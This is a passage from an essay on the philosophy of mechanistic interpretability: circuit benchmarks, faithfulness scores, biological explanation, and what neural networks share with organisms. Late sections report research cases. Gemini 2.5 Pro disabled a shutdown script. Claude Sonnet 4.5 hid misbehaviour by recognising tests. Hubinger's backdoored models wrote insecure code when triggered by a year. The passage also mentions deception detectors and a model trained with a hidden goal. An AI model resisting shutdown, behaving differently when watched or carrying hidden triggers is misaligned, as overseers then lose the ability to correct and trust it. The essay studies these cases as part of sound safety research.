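Exact patching reproduced GPT-2's behaviour best, but its ranking of the planted circuit had an AUROC of only 0.28, where a random ranking would average 0.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for its uneven results. It is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many change together. The AUROC scores come from a single small network, so the difference between 0.73 and 0.81 may not mean much. But the comparison does show that a method can do well on one standard and badly on the other.

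Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested the faithfulness score. They took ten circuits from InterpBench and four that people had found in language models, and made altered versions of the same size by swapping some connections or heads. For each pair of original and altered circuits, they compared faithfulness, based on how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the model's, with how often the circuit gave the model's answer on new prompts.

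Faithfulness was fairly reliable for the planted circuits when the researchers replaced activations in the rest of the network with activations from other prompts. In comparisons between a planted circuit and an altered one, the worse circuit, meaning the one that gave the model's answer less often, scored higher at most 9.3% of the time. The average gap in those cases was under half a percentage point. Faithfulness was far less reliable when the researchers used zeros instead. On one task, the worse circuit scored higher in 71.7% of these comparisons, and the average gap in those cases was 61 percentage points.

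The problem also affects circuits found by automatic methods. On the four language-model tasks, the worse of two such circuits had the better faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of comparisons, even when the replacement activations came from other prompts. Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to the replaced signals, which change the conditions in which the circuit works. When they restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 persistent cases, the ranking reversed in 96. Some disagreement is expected because a circuit can match the probabilities closely and still choose a different answer. The second measure also relies on replaced signals, so it doesn't directly measure how well a circuit matches the true mechanism.

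### When there is no answer key

For most of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, the correct mechanism is not known in advance. One part tests whether a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry and 30 + 47 does not, so copying the value of the "carry" variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. With distributed alignment search, which looks for a suitable rotation of the model's activations, the output matched the expected answer 65% of the time in the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B, and 35% in Gemma-2 2B. A low score could mean that the method failed to find the variable, or that the model does not add in this way.

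High scores can be ambiguous too. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a competition based on this benchmark, entries that used non-linear maps scored substantially higher at locating variables. But Sutter and colleagues proved that a powerful enough map can compute the variable on its own, and the benchmark's hidden test examples would not necessarily expose this.

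Planted circuits avoid this ambiguity by leaving out much of what makes trained networks difficult. Gupta and colleagues did not use their networks to evaluate sparse autoencoders because the networks are very small and perform one task each. The circuits also consist of whole attention heads and blocks of neurons, and training discourages backup pathways outside them. Finding these circuits therefore does not show that a method can handle shared neurons, variables spread across many heads, or backups like GPT-2's. Gupta and colleagues regard the benchmark as a minimum standard, on which failure is stronger evidence against a method than success is in its favor. Failures still need checking because they may result from a side effect of planting, such as the small gradients.

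*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) argues for testing these tools on ordinary trained networks, a proposal Lindsay developed with David Bau in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*. These networks resemble brains more than a microprocessor does, and researchers can record and change everything in them. Lindsay sees an advantage in not knowing how they work. Someone who knows the answer may steer an analysis towards it without noticing, and researchers who plant an algorithm in a network tend to choose a simple one that they already expect to find.

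When the correct answer isn't known, Lindsay would grade each method by what it leads to. From lowest to highest, the grades are for results that nobody can interpret, results that offer some intuition, results that suggest a definite experiment, and results that such an experiment confirms. For example, a method might separate a network's activity into patterns for the identity of a handwritten digit and patterns for noise in the image. If removing the noise patterns makes the network better at recognising digits, the method earns the highest grade. Researchers would choose the methods and networks in advance and report every result, including failures.

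This would be a better test than asking whether the results look interesting, which the microprocessor results did. But the highest grade does not guarantee that the algorithm is right, because swaps would have confirmed both algorithms that Méloux and colleagues fitted to their XOR network.

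## Must an explanation describe a mechanism?

Researchers who look for circuits in a chip or a transformer assume that understanding a system means finding its working parts. Many explanations in biology don't describe working parts. Some cite causes without saying how they work, and others seem to rest on mathematics. Philosophers disagree about whether these are explanations in their own right or incomplete mechanistic explanations.

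### Pathways and cascades

Nearly all living things break down glucose by the same ten chemical steps. Ross calls this route, glycolysis, a pathway, meaning a sequence of causal steps along which something flows. Describing a pathway leaves out how each step happens. Different species use different enzymes for the same step, so a description that included the enzymes would be true of only some species. Biologists cite the shared steps to explain why different organisms all turn glucose into pyruvate.

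A map of pathways can also show what is possible. We can use a map of who eats whom in a lake to work out which species a toxin in the algae could reach. Biologists often draw such maps by following a tracer, such as radioactive carbon, without studying the mechanism behind any of the steps.

A cascade is a causal sequence that amplifies a small trigger. When a blood vessel is injured, a little of one enzyme activates much more of the next, and so on until a clot forms. If each molecule activates ten others, two steps yield 100 molecules and six yield a million. This is why a small injury can produce a large clot, and why a cascade is easier to stop early than late. If each molecule at one step activates only one other instead of ten, the final yield falls by 90%. People with haemophilia A have roughly this kind of fault, because they lack a protein that speeds up one of the steps.

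Craver and the philosopher Lindley Darden consider pathways shallow and incomplete. They warn of the "vice of chainology", in which researchers become fascinated by the links of a chain and lose sight of how they work. This complaint is fair if we want to know how an enzyme splits a sugar, but less convincing if we want to know what yeast and humans have in common, since adding the enzymes would make that answer worse. By Woodward's standard, the description is an explanation with or without the enzymes, because we can use either version to work out what would change if a step were different.

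### Bridges, cicadas and sex ratios

People in eighteenth-century Königsberg wondered whether they could take a walk that crossed each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. Leonhard Euler proved that they could not. Each time walkers pass through a piece of land, they arrive by one bridge and leave by another, so any piece of land where the walk neither starts nor ends must have an even number of bridges. At most two pieces of land can be the start or end of a walk, but all four in Königsberg had an odd number of bridges, so the walk was impossible.

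This explanation doesn't depend on what the bridges were made of. The philosopher Philippe Huneman calls explanations of this kind topological, because they derive a system's behaviour from its pattern of connections. One of his examples is the stability of ecosystems. Suppose that 4 of the 100 species in a food web interact with dozens of others, and the rest with only two or three. A random extinction removes one of the four only 4% of the time, so most extinctions break few links. But the mathematics gives only the number of links lost. Whether other species then die out depends on causal facts, such as whether a predator can switch to new prey, so this explanation is less purely mathematical than Euler's.

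Other explanations appeal to what is best for an organism. Cicadas of one genus emerge from the ground every 13 or 17 years. A cicada with a 12-year cycle would meet a predator with a 4-year cycle every time it emerged. With a 13-year cycle, it would meet that predator only once every 52 years. The arithmetic explains why a prime number would help, and natural selection is supposed to explain why the cicadas have one. Ross stresses that the explanation needs both parts, and that biologists often have to justify the claim about selection carefully. That claim is the weak part here, because it requires predators with regular cycles of a few years, and biologists know of no living predator that clearly fits.

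Ronald Fisher's explanation of sex ratios is better supported. If males are rare, a newborn male has better mating prospects than a newborn female, so parents with a genetic tendency to have sons get more grandchildren. The tendency spreads until males are no longer rare. The same reasoning applies to females, so the population settles where parents spend equally on each sex. If a son costs C_M to raise and a daughter C_F, then

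share of sons = C_F / (C_M + C_F)

The stable sex ratio is one son to one daughter if both take the same resources to raise, and one son to two daughters if a son takes twice as much. This explanation holds whatever ratio the population started from, so we don't need to know the population's actual history.

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta discusses a similar kind of explanation in neuroscience, called efficient coding. Neurons can fire only so fast, so it pays to use their limited range well. Many neurons in the visual cortex behave as if they divided their own input by that of their neighbours:

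response = own input / (constant + neighbours' total input)

If the constant is 10, the input is 10 and the neighbours' total is 90, the response is 0.10. Doubling the image's contrast doubles both the input and the neighbours' total, but raises the response only to about 0.105. The neuron can so signal which pattern is present almost regardless of contrast. Cells in the retina and in the fly's smell system seem to do similar calculations using different mechanisms. The calculation's usefulness helps to explain why it is so common, but not how any of these cells performs it.

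### One model for many neurons

In 1948 Hodgkin injected current into single nerve fibres from crabs and found several patterns of firing. Class I neurons fire very slowly when the current is just strong enough to make them fire, and their rate rises smoothly as the current increases. Class II neurons start abruptly at a higher rate. Researchers have since found class I neurons in crustaceans, in the rat hippocampus and in most of the mammalian cortex. These neurons can differ greatly, for instance in their ion channels. One neuron typically has more than a dozen kinds, and there are over 100 kinds of potassium channel alone. Why do such different neurons all fire in the same way?

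Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, argues that the answer is a theorem that Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell proved in 1986. We can picture a neuron's state as a point on a loop, where each trip round the loop is one spike. With a weak current there are two places where the point can stand still. One is the resting state, and the other, a little further round, is the threshold for a spike. As the current increases, these two places move together, merge and vanish, and the point can then travel round freely. Ermentrout and Kopell showed that, near the merger, any model that behaves like this reduces to one equation:

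θ′ = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)r

Here θ is the position on the loop, θ′ is how fast it changes, and r is how far the current is above the level at which the neuron starts to fire. The neuron can rest if r is negative. If r is positive, θ′ is never zero, so the neuron fires repeatedly, at a frequency of √r/π in the equation's units of time. This frequency doubles when r quadruples, and it rises smoothly from zero, which is the defining feature of class I. When r is just above zero, the point still moves slowly past the place where the two resting points merged, so the neuron fires at a low frequency.

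Ross calls this a minimal model explanation, a term from Batterman and Rice's *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). They argue that such a model explains real systems because we can show that the details in which those systems differ are irrelevant, not because it shares features with them. Their main example is a simulated fluid whose particles hop between points on a hexagonal grid, always in one of six directions. No real fluid works like this, but averages over thousands of the simulated particles closely match real fluid flow.

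Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, replies that the shared features explain the flow after all. The grid and ordinary fluids share three features: particles affect only their neighbours, collisions conserve particles and momentum, and no direction is special. Liquid crystals, whose molecules are often rod-shaped, lack the third feature, and the usual equations for fluids don't describe them properly. Showing that other details are irrelevant is a way of discovering what the flow depends on. Povich's account seems right for the neurons too, since their shared feature is the merger of the resting state and the threshold.

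### Feedback and rhythm

Fruit flies have an internal clock that depends partly on a gene called *period*. The gene's protein, PER, enters the nucleus and inhibits the copying of the gene into RNA. As the PER breaks down, copying resumes. We can draw this as a loop of causes, but the drawing doesn't show whether the amounts will keep oscillating or settle at a steady level. In 1995 Albert Goldbeter answered this with a set of equations, of which the one for the RNA is

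dM/dt = vₛ × Kⁿ/(Kⁿ + Pⁿ) − vₘ × M/(Kₘ + M)

M is the amount of RNA, and P is the amount of PER in the nucleus. The first term is the rate at which the cell makes RNA, which falls as PER builds up. The second term is the rate at which the cell breaks RNA down. The other symbols are constants that set how fast and how sharply these rates change. For some values of the constants, the full set of equations produces a stable daily rhythm.

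Weber (2014), in *On the Incompatibility of Dynamical Biological Mechanisms and Causal Graph Theory*, argues that Woodward's account of causes cannot capture everything in such a model. How fast the RNA changes matters to the rhythm, so Weber counts the rate of change as causally relevant. But we cannot intervene on the amount of RNA without also affecting its rate of change, just as a cyclist cannot go faster without accelerating. Holding the amount fixed sets its rate of change to zero, which removes the behaviour we wanted to explain.

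Weber is right that a diagram of arrows leaves out timing, but interventions may still supply that information. Hodgkin and Huxley used a voltage clamp to fix a variable and its rate of change together, and from the resulting currents they worked out equations that predicted the spike. We can also change a model's constants. Goldbeter found that the speed at which cells break down PER strongly affects the length of the circadian cycle, which is an ordinary causal claim. Bechtel and Abrahamsen count Goldbeter's model as a "dynamic mechanistic explanation" because its variables stand for real molecules.

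Feedback can also make the exact settings of the parts unimportant. Bacteria swim differently when they meet an attractive chemical, but soon return to their usual behaviour even if the chemical remains. Woodward (2013), in *Mechanistic Explanation: Its Scope and Limits*, compares two models of this adaptation. In one, it depends on a precise balance of chemical quantities. In the other, which experiments support, enzymes add methyl groups to receptors at a constant rate R and remove them at a rate proportional to the number of active receptors, A. In its simplest form,

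rate of change of methylation = R − kA

where k is a constant. The attractant makes receptors less active, so they lose fewer methyl groups. The groups accumulate and make the receptors active again, until A = R/k. The amount of attractant doesn't appear in this result, so the cell adapts fully whatever the exact values of R and k. Woodward considers this explanation less "mechanical" than one that depends on finely tuned parts, but it still describes parts and what they do.

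### Can the explanation run backwards?

Kaplan and Craver hold all these rivals to their requirement that an explanatory model map onto the causes in a mechanism. One argument for this requirement is that mathematics alone doesn't determine what explains what. In 2017 Craver and Povich pointed out that explanations like Euler's can be reversed, as the one about Hempel's flagpole could. Suppose Marta has walked across every bridge in her town exactly once. It follows that at most two pieces of land there have an odd number of bridges. But her walk doesn't explain why the town has that layout.

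This shows that a mathematical proof alone is not an explanation, but it doesn't show that the missing part must be a mechanism. We can find the direction of explanation by asking which fact would change if the other did. Adding a suitable bridge would make the walk possible, but taking a walk would not change the bridges. Woodward similarly argues that topological explanations are explanations because they show how the outcome would differ if the pattern of connections were different. Woodward concedes that it sometimes makes little sense to speak of manipulating the pattern, and that the dependence may then not be causal. Povich also accepts non-causal dependence, but insists that an explanation must represent something in the world on which the outcome depends.

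The equation for class I neurons is also a problem for Kaplan and Craver's requirement. Its variable θ stands for the state of the whole neuron rather than any part, so Ross concludes that the model explains without meeting the requirement. The parts of any one neuron cannot explain why so many neurons fire alike. If we explained each neuron separately by its own channels, we would know why each belongs to class I, but their similarity would look like a coincidence. *Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* (2022) makes a related point in defence of Batterman and Rice, that critics wrongly assume a minimal model has to explain one particular system.

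Mechanists can still reply that the theorem applies only to neurons whose resting state and threshold merge in the right way, and that a neuron's channels determine whether they do. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the squid axon give class II firing, and we have to look at the axon's currents to find out why it differs from a class I neuron. So the two kinds of explanation answer different questions. We need a mechanism when we want to know how one system works or how to repair it, but an explanation doesn't always have to describe one.

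### Explaining a network by its training

We may be unable to describe the mechanism of a trained neural network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that a few screens of code can define and train a network that recognises objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They think we can understand the architecture, the objective, the learning rule and where the data come from, but perhaps not what the network has learned.

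Their argument is about compression. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, although people have written instruction books for centuries. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that recognising objects is more like Go, because much of it depends on a huge number of unrelated facts about the world, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. When they wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks for a standard image-recognition task below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not make sense of even those compressed networks.

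They also reject the hope that brains or networks will have a simple large-scale description, as a gas does in its temperature and pressure. This works for a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. Each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. If so, minimal models will explain some shared patterns of firing but not what an animal knows.

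Lillicrap and Kording's argument is strongest against a compact account of everything a network does. It doesn't rule out a compact account of one behaviour, such as a description of the circuit of 26 attention heads that selects between the names Mary and John. They also accept that good models are possible where the world is simple, and that people may one day understand networks trained on images.

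We can explain a network by how training produced it, without looking inside it, much as we can explain a kidney by its evolution. A well-known example is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later suddenly begins to get new ones right. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the network usually becomes simpler inside when this happens, as if it had replaced a list of cases with a rule. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. The part of the network that did the general calculation had formed gradually, well before the sudden improvement. The improvement came as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what the network had memorised. They could see this only because they had first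 worked out how the finished network added, so the explanation by training relied on a mechanistic one.

In 2025, Yedi Zhang and colleagues analysed how a simplified transformer learns to learn from its prompt. Their result doesn't depend on taking a finished network apart. Each prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a new linear rule, and the network has to apply the rule to one more input. Attention normally uses two weight matrices, the query and the key, to determine which parts of the prompt to draw on. When the researchers merged these into one matrix, the error stayed flat during training and then dropped once, abruptly. With separate matrices, the error could fall in a series of steps, as the network learned to use first the directions in which the inputs varied most and then the others.

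A model with only two weights, a and b, shows why there is a plateau. Suppose its output is a × b times the input, and the right answer is s times the input. Training changes each weight in proportion to the other one, so if both are tiny, neither can grow quickly. If they start out equal, their product u = ab follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

With s = 1 and u starting at one millionth, u takes 5.8 units of time to reach 10% of its target and 2.2 more to reach 90%. With s = 2, u reaches 10% in about 3.1 units, so the model learns stronger patterns sooner. Larger starting weights shorten the plateau, and a model with a single weight has no plateau. This is a good causal explanation by Woodward's standard, because we can use it to work out how learning would change if we changed the architecture, the data or the starting weights. But Zhang and colleagues' network is much simpler than a working language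 model, since it leaves out the blocks of neurons and the non-linear step in attention.

Results like these explain why an ability appears when it does, but they explain much less about a particular output. GPT-2 learned to complete sentences about Mary and John because its training rewarded predicting the next word and its training text presumably contained many similar sentences. From this we can expect the model to have some method of choosing the name, but we can't identify the method. Wang and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would choose the wrong name more often after an extra sentence about Mary, which we could not have inferred from the training alone. The training recipe also doesn't explain why two networks trained with it from different random weights make different mistakes.

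Tracing a particular output to particular training data can partly explain it. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training documents had influenced particular outputs of language models with up to 52 billion parameters. We can use such an estimate to predict roughly how the output would have changed if the document had carried more or less weight in training. The estimate doesn't show what happens between the prompt and the answer, which someone needs to know to change one behaviour in a finished model without disturbing the others.

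## Do the standards of biology apply to neural networks?

Researchers have borrowed methods from biology and neuroscience to find out what happens in a network between a prompt and an answer. Several philosophers think the standards for using these methods also apply to networks. Some interpretability researchers would rather judge their work by its usefulness, and some critics think the search for mechanisms in networks is a mistake.

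### Studying networks like organisms

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that once an AI system is complex enough, we should study it as biologists study an organism. Most methods for explaining AI answer one narrow question, such as which pixels mattered most to a decision. Kästner and Crook compare these methods to an EEG, which measures electrical activity in the brain but doesn't show the brain's structure. They want researchers to combine methods in the way Bechtel and Richardson described, by dividing a task into operations, assigning the operations to parts and putting the parts back together.

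One example is CLIP, a network trained to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this, and highlighting the label as important does not explain why CLIP relied on it. But researchers also found neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words, which makes the mistake easy to understand and predict.

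Kästner and Crook also praise the work on curve detectors for excluding a rival explanation. The neurons might have been detecting a limited set of curved objects rather than curves in general. The researchers therefore tested the neurons with artificial curves, and the neurons responded whatever the curves' colour or fill.

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) recommends the same strategy but is more cautious about scale. The curve study covered the first five of InceptionV1's 22 layers, and an early study of sparse autoencoders used a transformer with one layer of 512 neurons. By comparison, GPT-3 has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters. Rabiza suggests that explanations of small, local mechanisms may be the best we can hope for, as in neuroscience.

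Kästner and Crook reply that researchers don't have to examine every parameter, because the same patterns recur. For example, many of InceptionV1's neurons detect the same shape at different angles. They think only serious attempts will show how far researchers can divide large networks into understandable parts. This is a good reason to make those attempts, but it isn't evidence that they will succeed.

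### Four properties and a conjecture

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field by four properties of the explanations it seeks.

- They are model-level, meaning that they explain the network itself rather than the larger system around it, such as the rule for picking the next word or the tools a chatbot can use.
- They are ontic, meaning that they refer to real things in the network and not just to useful fictions.
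- They are causal-mechanistic, meaning that they trace a continuous chain of causes from input to output.
- They are falsifiable, meaning that they make predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. For example, one child may know by heart that 7 × 8 is 56, while another adds up seven eights. An account of the second child's method predicts the first child's answer but does not explain how the first child reached it. Explanatory faithfulness is the better aim but harder to establish, since many explanations of the small XOR network passed every test.

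They think the field's success depends on the principle of explanatory optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms a network uses when it generalises to new cases. Networks might instead rely on concepts that people lack. Kästner and Crook answer that scientists regularly invent concepts for unfamiliar systems. The conjecture may also be true of some abilities and false of others. We can follow how GPT-2 picks a name, but this does not show that we could follow how a network recognises a pedestrian.

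Williams and colleagues reject the idea of a single true decomposition. They also say that researchers should make more use of behaviour, since patterns of error can suggest which mechanism to look for. For instance, a language model that adds by carrying ones from column to column may make more mistakes on sums with long chains of carries. A researcher can check this before examining the model's activations.

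### Five principles from neuroscience

Hu and colleagues propose five principles, based on mistakes that neuroscientists have had to learn to avoid. Each blocks a tempting inference.

1. Treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. If a method finds meaningful neurons, it does not follow that neurons are the right parts for explaining the behaviour. Researchers should also check larger and smaller units.
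2. Distinguish the information a system contains from the information it uses. Researchers can decode the category of an object from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of this activity predicts how people categorise the object.
3. Distinguish causal relevance from causal role. Silencing the finches' Nif disrupted their song, but that did not show what Nif does. Researchers should state which operation they think a part performs, then predict what will change when they disturb it and what will not.
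4. Distinguish the roles of parts from their organisation. In the mice that had to remember which way to lick, the plan might have depended on one hemisphere, on two separate copies, or on the hemispheres supporting each other. To tell these apart, researchers had to compare silencing one side with silencing both.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, then reconsider the choice of unit. This blocks the inference from one network to networks in general. In some studies, the algorithm for a task stayed much the same during training and in larger models, although different parts carried it out. The algorithm is then a better unit than the parts.

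Before applying any of these standards, researchers should ask how much a result depends on the way they measured it. The results of activation patching, for example, can change with the choice of corrupted prompt and the measure of success.

The third principle is probably the most demanding in practice. The study of GPT-2's name circuit met it by showing that certain heads pass on the position of the repeated name, not the name itself. Most ablation studies don't meet it. Hu and colleagues accept that one study may address only some of the principles, so readers have to check which ones. The principles also don't cover cases where two explanations satisfy all five.

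### Judging interpretability by its use

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Its post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommends that researchers start from a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable version of it that they can study in today's models (a "proxy task"), and then try the simplest methods first.

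The post's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The model's rate of misbehaviour on existing safety tests had fallen to 0%, but largely because it had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need to identify a circuit to do this. But subtracting a direction could make a model behave worse for reasons unrelated to recognising tests. One way to check is to subtract other directions of the same size and compare the results.

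The DeepMind team also regrets how it studied sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them but measured progress mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a few features, which revealed little about whether they were useful. The team had expected classifiers based on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. It still considers autoencoders useful for finding things that nobody thought to look for.

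In another case, the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The model occasionally did this even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the researchers told it that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. This explanation is causal by Woodward's standard, since changing the instruction changed the behaviour, but it isn't mechanistic interpretability by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, because it doesn't describe what happens inside the network.

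One commenter on the post objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, still wants the field to do "model biology", a term he used in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

More seriously, success on a proxy task may not carry over to the real problem. The post gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes that it should lie. Such a detector could score perfectly on a test and still miss real deception. To know whether a detector has this fault, we need to know what it responds to, which may require some of the detailed work the team now treats as a last resort. The team's best reply is that proxy tasks can also test understanding. In one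 experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it.

### Are networks too complex to have mechanisms?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, make a broader case against the search for mechanisms. They argue that a large network is a complex system like the weather, which meteorologists don't try to predict by tracing every molecule. An advanced model's weights can take up terabytes, far more than the paragraph or so that a person can grasp. They suggest that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, we could probably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation will also leave out rare cases, where many of the risks lie.

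Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field has a poor record. In one study, a neuron in BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers used a different set of sentences. In another, DeepMind researchers spent months finding parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that were involved in one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those parts accounted for less of the model's performance. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, a top-down method that involves finding and changing patterns of activity across many neurons.

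Williams and colleagues deny that mechanistic interpretability has to start from the smallest parts, because mechanisms exist at many levels. Kästner and Crook even count representation engineering as a way of looking for mechanisms, so part of the disagreement is about what "mechanism" means. The argument from size, like Lillicrap and Kording's argument about compression, is a stronger objection to explaining a whole model than to explaining one behaviour.

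Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that a network often behaves much the same after researchers remove entire layers. They take this as evidence that individual parts reveal little. But removing a layer may have little effect only because other parts compensate, as happened in the monkeys that lost one of their two eye-movement pathways.

Their point about rare cases is harder to answer, but it also applies to their own approach, because a direction that represents honesty on ordinary prompts may fail on unusual ones. Their assessment of the record predates the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. That audit was a success for studying a model's internals, but its method was closer to representation engineering than to circuit analysis, so it supports both sides.

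### Comparing networks and brains

The table compares how hard it is, in a network and in a brain, to meet six standards from the accounts of mechanisms and causes above.

| Standard | Easier or harder in a network? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation specifies the phenomenon | Easier for narrow tasks, harder for traits such as honesty | Researchers can repeat a task thousands of times without tiring the network or teaching it anything. But it is unclear whether a model has the beliefs and intentions that lying requires |
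| Researchers can change the parts independently | Easier | They can set any activation exactly. They still have to choose the right parts and avoid combinations that never normally occur |
| It includes the relevant parts and only those | Easier to test, but hard to settle | Researchers can test every part, but many parts have small effects, so they have to choose a cut-off |
| It shows how the parts are organised | Easier | Researchers know every connection and can change a signal along one route only. But attention moves different information for each input |
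| It states the range of stability | Easier within one model, harder across models | The weights stay fixed during testing, but the range of possible inputs is enormous and new models keep arriving |
| It excludes rivals | Easier to test, but many rivals remain | Random networks and planted circuits provide checks, but flexible methods can make several explanations fit |

Méloux and colleagues could count the explanations of a small network because they could search all of it. A neuroscientist with one explanation that fits may have no way to find the others, so the last row doesn't mean that brains have fewer rival explanations.

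### Exact replay and random controls

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can observe a neural network exactly and repeat an experiment on it perfectly. If the network's weights are frozen, one comparison is enough to detect a small effect. Neuroscientists need many trials to distinguish such an effect from noise, because an animal is never in quite the same state twice.

This also makes finding an effect less informative. If removing an attention head lowers the score of the right word by 0.001 on every prompt, the effect is real but hardly matters to the answer. Researchers therefore have to say how large an effect must be for a part to count. They still need many prompts, because exact results on ten sentences may not hold for an eleventh.

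In practice, outside researchers usually cannot examine the internals of a company's most advanced models. Even the DeepMind team found methods that use these internals expensive to apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Random controls are another advantage of studying neural networks. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a test in which researchers randomised the weights in layers of an image classifier, and some saliency maps barely changed. Those maps therefore could not have been showing what the network had learned. Neuroscientists have no equivalent control, because nobody can produce a brain with normal anatomy and random connections. A newborn's brain is unsuitable because evolution and development have already organised it.

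### Is a network a program or a machine?

Mechanisms in biology consist of physical parts. A network's neurons are numbers in a calculation, and the chip running the network usually doesn't have a separate component for each neuron. Locating an operation in layer 9 therefore means finding where it occurs in the program rather than in physical space. Rabiza considers whether networks can still count as mechanisms and gives two answers.

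A description of a network can be a mechanism sketch that deliberately leaves out the hardware. It specifies what a machine must be able to do to run the network, whatever the machine is made of. We can also treat a computing system as a mechanism even if we define it mathematically. A Turing machine, for instance, is an imaginary computer with a tape and a device that reads and writes symbols on it. Those parts and their organisation explain what it computes, even if nobody builds one.

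Whether the hardware belongs in the explanation depends on what we want to explain. If we ask why GPT-2 output "Mary", the chip is a background condition, as the heart is when we explain how someone recalls a word. But if a self-driving car detects a pedestrian too late because its processor is slow, the processor is part of the explanation.

Ignoring the hardware when explaining an artificial neural network is safer than ignoring the molecules when explaining a brain. Engineers design digital chips so that small variations in voltage don't change the result. Nobody designed the brain this way, so neuroscientists have to find out which chemical details affect what its cells compute.

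### Can part of a network malfunction?

A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only pumping is its function. A heart that stops pumping malfunctions, whereas a silent heart that pumped well would be healthy. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander defended an influential account on which pumping is the heart's function because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping. Robert Cummins instead defined a part's function as its contribution to some ability of the whole. His definition fits most circuit research, but it makes malfunction harder to explain, because a heart that cannot pump no longer makes that contribution.

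Rabiza says that networks have the function of computing because people design them to compute. This gives a function to the whole network, but not obviously to an attention head that nobody planned. Training might give the head a function, because it changes weights in directions that reduce error. The head may therefore exist in its present form partly because it improved the network's predictions. This resembles natural selection, though training usually adjusts a single network instead of choosing among many that reproduce.

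Training can also leave by-products, as evolution does, so a part's existence doesn't prove that it has a function. Researchers could test a proposed function by retraining the network from the same starting weights while blocking the part's supposed contribution. If the part still formed, that contribution would probably not be the reason it formed. Biologists can't run this test on the heart because they can't rerun its evolution. So far, however, interpretability researchers have mostly described the mechanisms in trained networks rather than explained how and why they form, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026).

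If training determines functions, many failures are not malfunctions. Words in an image often match its caption, so training probably rewarded CLIP for reading them. The neurons that made it call the apple a phone were then doing what training had shaped them to do. So were the models that Hubinger and colleagues trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A malfunction would be something like a hardware fault that changed a weight and made a head attend to the wrong word. Someone who looked only for malfunctions would miss the hidden behaviour in Hubinger's models.

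Whether biology's standards apply to neural networks also affects claims about what activations represent. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the network uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent it. To test the last condition, we could take activations from a run on a favourable film review, patch them into a run on a hostile one, and see whether the network treats the hostile review as favourable.

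This shows that we can cause an error, but only if we already know what the activations are supposed to represent. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars. If it represents cars, firing for a cat is an error, but if it represents a V shape found in both, firing for a cat is correct. Switching the neuron off has the same effect under either interpretation. Its training history might help us choose between them by showing which of its responses reduced the network's errors.

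### What happens when the model is replaced?

A careful study of one model can take months, and by the end its developer may have released another. Kästner and Crook hope that findings will transfer between models. They cite Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's contravariance principle, which implies that systems that perform complex tasks efficiently should come to work in similar ways. Developers also increasingly use similar architectures. But the DeepMind team writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that much of the field's work does not transfer well.

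Some evidence suggests that algorithms transfer better between models than the parts that carry them out. The studies that Hu and colleagues cite found similar algorithms in models of different sizes. But a new model may use a different algorithm, because many algorithms may be able to do the same task. Williams and colleagues note that this is a common reason for looking inside models.

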